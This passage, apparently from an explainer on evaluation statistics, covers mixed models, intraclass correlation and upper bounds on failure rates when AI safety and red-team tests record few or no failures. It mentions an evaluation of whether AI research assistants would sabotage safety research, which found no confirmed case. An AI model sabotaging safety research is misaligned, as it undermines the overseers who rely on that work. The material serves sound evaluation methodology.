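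Messing then used these estimates to divide a fixed budget between questions, prompts and repeated runs. The best plan was to add questions first and try more prompts once the questions ran out. Asking each question three times with one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the best plan did. The breakdown also makes it easy to recalculate the standard error for a different target. If a new version of the test would keep the same subject categories, the 7.7% from categories drops out and the standard error falls by about 4%.

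Partial pooling makes mixed models useful for reporting results by source when each source has few answers, because separate averages would be very noisy. Suppose an AI model averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 points across sources, and gets all five questions from one source right. Its raw score for that source is 100%, but a linear mixed model would estimate about 81%, because five right answers could easily be luck. After 50 right answers out of 50, the estimate would be about 96%.

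A mixed model can also handle several groupings at once. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tests systems that search for relevant documents, using a model with a random effect for each dataset and another for each search query within a dataset. With the basic clustered standard error, the analyst would have to choose one of these groupings.

### What can go wrong

These benefits depend on choosing suitable random effects, and a random effect can be wrong even when it represents the right group. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, asked AI models to copy long texts of random words while replacing some of them according to rules. The GPT-4o mini data contained about 8.2 million word positions from roughly 5,000 requests. When the outcome was whether the AI model kept its place in the text, the random effect for each request had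 an average variance of 12.36 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to a latent ICC of 0.79. The millions of positions therefore carry far less information than the same number of independent positions would.

Most mixed models assume that this variance is the same for every request. Kutomanov found that it changed with text length and other kinds of load, and let it vary in the model. A constant variance would tend to make intervals too narrow where requests differ most and too wide where they differ least. Using a single effect per request is still a simplification because it ignores word order. If an answer stops early, all the later words are missing, so failures occur in long runs.

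Prior distributions matter most when there are few groups. The first HiBayES example has only two domains, and its prior gives a 95% chance that the standard deviation between domains is below 0.2 in log-odds. The estimated accuracies of 84% and 47% are 1.8 apart in log-odds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.3. Two domains are too little evidence to overcome the prior, so the most probable value after combining the prior with the data is only about 0.35. This hardly affects the separate domain scores, which are based on thousands of answers, but it would make predictions for a third domain much too confident.

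With few groups, the variance between them is hard to estimate precisely, even without a strong prior. In one experiment with six AI models, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated a between-model variance of 1.86, or a latent ICC of 0.36, and describes this estimate as very imprecise. If the AI models were a random sample with normally distributed effects, the 95% interval for the variance would run from about 0.7 to 11 (ICCs of 0.18 to 0.77), even with unlimited data on each model.

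Related AI models may share strengths and weaknesses on particular questions, so dependence between them is another risk. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for questions that are unusually easy or hard for one family of AI models after allowing for overall ability. It estimated these effects separately in two halves of the models' owners and described some of them as reproducible.

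This reduces the value of pooling results across AI models. If 22 models' departures from a question's general difficulty had a correlation of 0.3, the models would provide about as much information about that difficulty as three independent ones. An effect for each pairing of model family and question can represent the overlap, but only if the evaluation includes several families with several members each.

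An analyst who knows which questions belong to which cluster can check a mixed model by calculating the clustered standard error for each score. With many clusters of similar size, the two methods should give similar standard errors when they estimate the same quantity. If the mixed model's standard error is much smaller, the model probably omits a random effect or uses a strong prior.

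## Safety tests with few or no failures

Safety tests often use many variants of one prompt template, so their prompts form clusters. They look for behaviour that a well-trained model rarely shows, such as helping with a harmful request, and many find few failures or none. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether AI research assistants would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. Such a result is reassuring, but the usual error bars cannot show how high the true failure rate might be.

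### Why the usual methods break down

If a model fails on none of the prompts, the naive and clustered standard errors of its failure rate are both zero, as they are on a benchmark where every answer is right. Both methods therefore give a confidence interval from 0% to 0%, whether the test had ten prompts or ten thousand.

When a test records no failures, a mixed model has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. A failure rate of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so lowering β always improves the fit. Software may print an estimate anyway, but *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) warns that in such cases the finite estimates and standard errors are "mere artefacts". Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2022), in *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression*, add a penalty that keeps the estimates finite.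 However, the choice of penalty then determines how far above zero the estimated failure rate lies.

With no failures, the ICC is also impossible to estimate, because both the variance between templates and the total variance are zero. A single failure hardly helps, because it doesn't reveal whether failures come in groups. If a model fails on one of 300 prompts, the naive and clustered standard errors are both about 0.33 percentage points, whatever the true ICC.

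### An upper bound for independent prompts

The evaluator can instead ask which failure rates would make a clean result surprising. If the prompts are independent, a model passes all 300 with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of prompts. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, for side effects that no trial participant had. The result is an upper bound, not an estimate, so a small trial of a harmless drug still gives a high figure. The exact formula also works at other confidence levels. At 99%, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the bound rises to 1.5%.

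The calculation assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound on the true rate is 0.99%/0.8, or about 1.2%. The sabotage evaluation relied on people to review transcripts, partly because an automatic grader is hard to tune without confirmed examples of sabotage.

### Thirty templates with ten variants each

Now suppose that the 300 prompts are ten variants of each of 30 templates, and assume an ICC of 0.5. The quickest correction uses the design effect:

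1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.
2. The effective sample size is 300/5.5, or about 55.
3. The upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/54.5) = 5.3%.

The beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, gives the probability of a clean result directly. With an ICC of 0.5, a + b = 1, so a = p and b = 1 − p. The first variant of a template passes with probability 1 − p. If it passes, the second passes with probability 1 − p/2, and if both pass, the third passes with probability 1 − p/3. Hence

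probability that all ten variants pass = (1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3) … (1 − p/10)

The bound is the value of p at which this product, raised to the power of 30, equals 0.05. That value is 3.38%, where the product is 0.905. This bound is well below the shortcut's 5.3% but more than three times the bound for independent prompts.

The shortcut is too pessimistic here because the design effect measures variance, which depends heavily on templates with many failures. When failures are rare, the design effect is roughly the average number of failures on a template chosen by picking a failure at random, so a template with nine failures is nine times as likely to be chosen as a template with one. But a clean result only requires that no template has any failures, so it doesn't matter how many times a failing template would have failed. At p = 3.38%, the beta-binomial model implies that 9.5% of templates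 have at least one failure, and these have 3.6 failures on average, compared with the design effect of 5.5. For ruling out failures, the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 87 independent ones.

The 3.4% bound is exact only if the beta-binomial model is right, because other statistical models with the same ICC give different bounds. If the AI model never fails on most templates and fails about half the time on the rest, an ICC of 0.5 gives a bound of 5.0%. If half of all failures come from templates that always produce a failure and the other half are scattered evenly, the bound is 1.8%. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* describes a similar choice in health surveys. One method assumes a beta-binomial distribution, while another uses the design effect to specify only the mean and variance, which alone don't determine the probability of seeing no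 failures.

One upper bound on the failure rate p assumes only that the templates are independent draws from the population of interest, and needs no assumption about the ICC or the distribution. A template's ten variants cannot all pass more often than a single randomly chosen variant does, so the probability of no failures across 30 templates is at most (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of 9.5%, the same as for 30 independent prompts.

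The same methods work when there are a few failures. With one failure in 300 prompts, the upper bound is 1.6% if the prompts are independent and 4.3% under the beta-binomial model with an ICC of 0.5.

### What a clean result can establish

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs calculates how much evidence a red-team test provides when it finds no failures. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. If the prompts are independent, a model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 of them without a failure. Seven of the eight test suites Kaur examined have at least that many prompts. Meeting the same 5% threshold for a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest suite.

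Clustering weakens this evidence. In Kaur's example, with 25 prompts per template and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. Kaur describes putting this effective size into a formula for independent prompts as a heuristic, and recommends the beta-binomial model instead. The exact interval for independent trials also requires a whole number of trials, and an effective sample size usually isn't a whole number.

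Under both approaches, clustering makes a result with no failures more likely at any given failure rate. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent prompts. If the prompts are instead ten variants of each of 30 templates, with an ICC of 0.5, that chance rises to 41% under the beta-binomial model.

Correlation between prompts also reduces how much a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. In one of Kaur's examples, a clean result on 520 independent prompts is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. If the prompts were ten variants of each of 52 templates, again with an ICC of 0.5, it would be only about twice as likely.

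Kaur would also accept generalised estimating equations (GEE) for the clustered interval. GEE can work when there are enough failures, but with none it has the same problem as the clustered standard error.

### Prompts and responses

Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur concludes that nobody can calculate the failure rate per response, which matters more to users.

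The card allows a rough range for the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four failed prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples. If the other three were similar, the ICC between responses to the same prompt would be about 0.5.

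Counting a prompt as a failure if any response fails also makes the result depend on the number of responses sampled per prompt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that provokes harmful output 1% of the time, which has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 attempts. A report should therefore state whether its failure rate refers to prompts or responses, and how many responses each prompt received.

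### When failures share a cause across tests

Correlation can also come from sources other than templates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. Evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each step and check whether it completes that step. In one published evaluation, two models each failed all ten attempts at each of four steps.

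If success at each step is independent of the others, the probability of completing all four steps in one pass is the product of their success rates. Among the combinations of rates that give 40 straight failures at least a 2.5% chance, this product is largest when every rate is 8.8%, so the 97.5% upper bound is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. But a shared cause, such as a skill that all four steps require, could make the agent succeed at all of them or none. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a formula by Bishop and Povyakalo that allows any dependence between the parts of a system. For these 40 failed attempts, the formula gives an upper bound of 9.2%, about 1,500 times as high. We can't tell from the attempts alone which bound is appropriate.

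Adaptive testing creates another kind of dependence. If a tester chooses each of a hundred prompts based on the previous response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. An independent repeat would have to start over with a different tester or random seed.

### Choosing an ICC and designing the test

Evaluators can't estimate the ICC from a test with no failures, so they have to take it from elsewhere. The best source is probably an earlier test that used the same templates on a model that failed more often. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected suitable data by giving 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, with 20 responses per request from each model. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests received different verdicts across the 20 responses. An analyst could use the individual verdicts to estimate the ICC between responses to the same request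 and, with template labels, between requests.

A borrowed ICC can be wrong for several reasons:

- **Failure rate.** Rare outcomes often have lower ICCs. In *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, which covers severe complications of pregnancy, the ICC was 0.334 for severe hypertension (18.3% of women) but 0.005 for uterine rupture (0.3%). The probit model predicts such a fall, so an ICC from a weaker model may give too cautious a bound. It could still be too low if the new model's rare failures affect whole templates.
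- **Few templates.** *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes* passes on a warning from Donner and Klar that estimates from fewer than about 40 clusters are unstable.
- **Different models.** In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, an AI judge's ICC had no apparent relation to its size or family, so a similar model is not necessarily a good guide.

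Reporting the bound for several ICCs is therefore better than relying on one. The 95% upper bounds for no failures in 30 templates of ten variants each are as follows.

| Assumed ICC | Design-effect shortcut | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.8 | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The conclusion depends on whether the ICC is nearer 0.2 or 0.5 if the highest acceptable failure rate is 2%, but the ICC doesn't affect the conclusion if the limit is 10%.

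Readers can make this calculation if the evaluator publishes the number of templates and how many variants each has. Few developers publish even the numbers of failures and trials. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers for both, and no information about dependence. Where scenarios combine several parts, the evaluator should list each part. The sabotage evaluation, for instance, paired research motivations with activities, so two scenarios could share a motivation or an activity.

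Adding templates lowers the bound more than adding variants does. Under the beta-binomial model with an ICC of 0.5, doubling the variants to 20 per template lowers the bound from 3.4% to 2.8%, while doubling the templates to 60 lowers it to 1.7%. If the tested model instead fails about half the time on a few templates and never on the others, adding variants leaves the bound at 5.0%, because ten variants already expose nearly every bad template.

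More templates can make up for fewer prompts, as *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* points out for surveys with smaller clusters. If a test uses three variants of each of 60 templates and finds no failures on the 180 prompts, the beta-binomial bound is 2.7%, lower than the 3.4% from the original 300 prompts.
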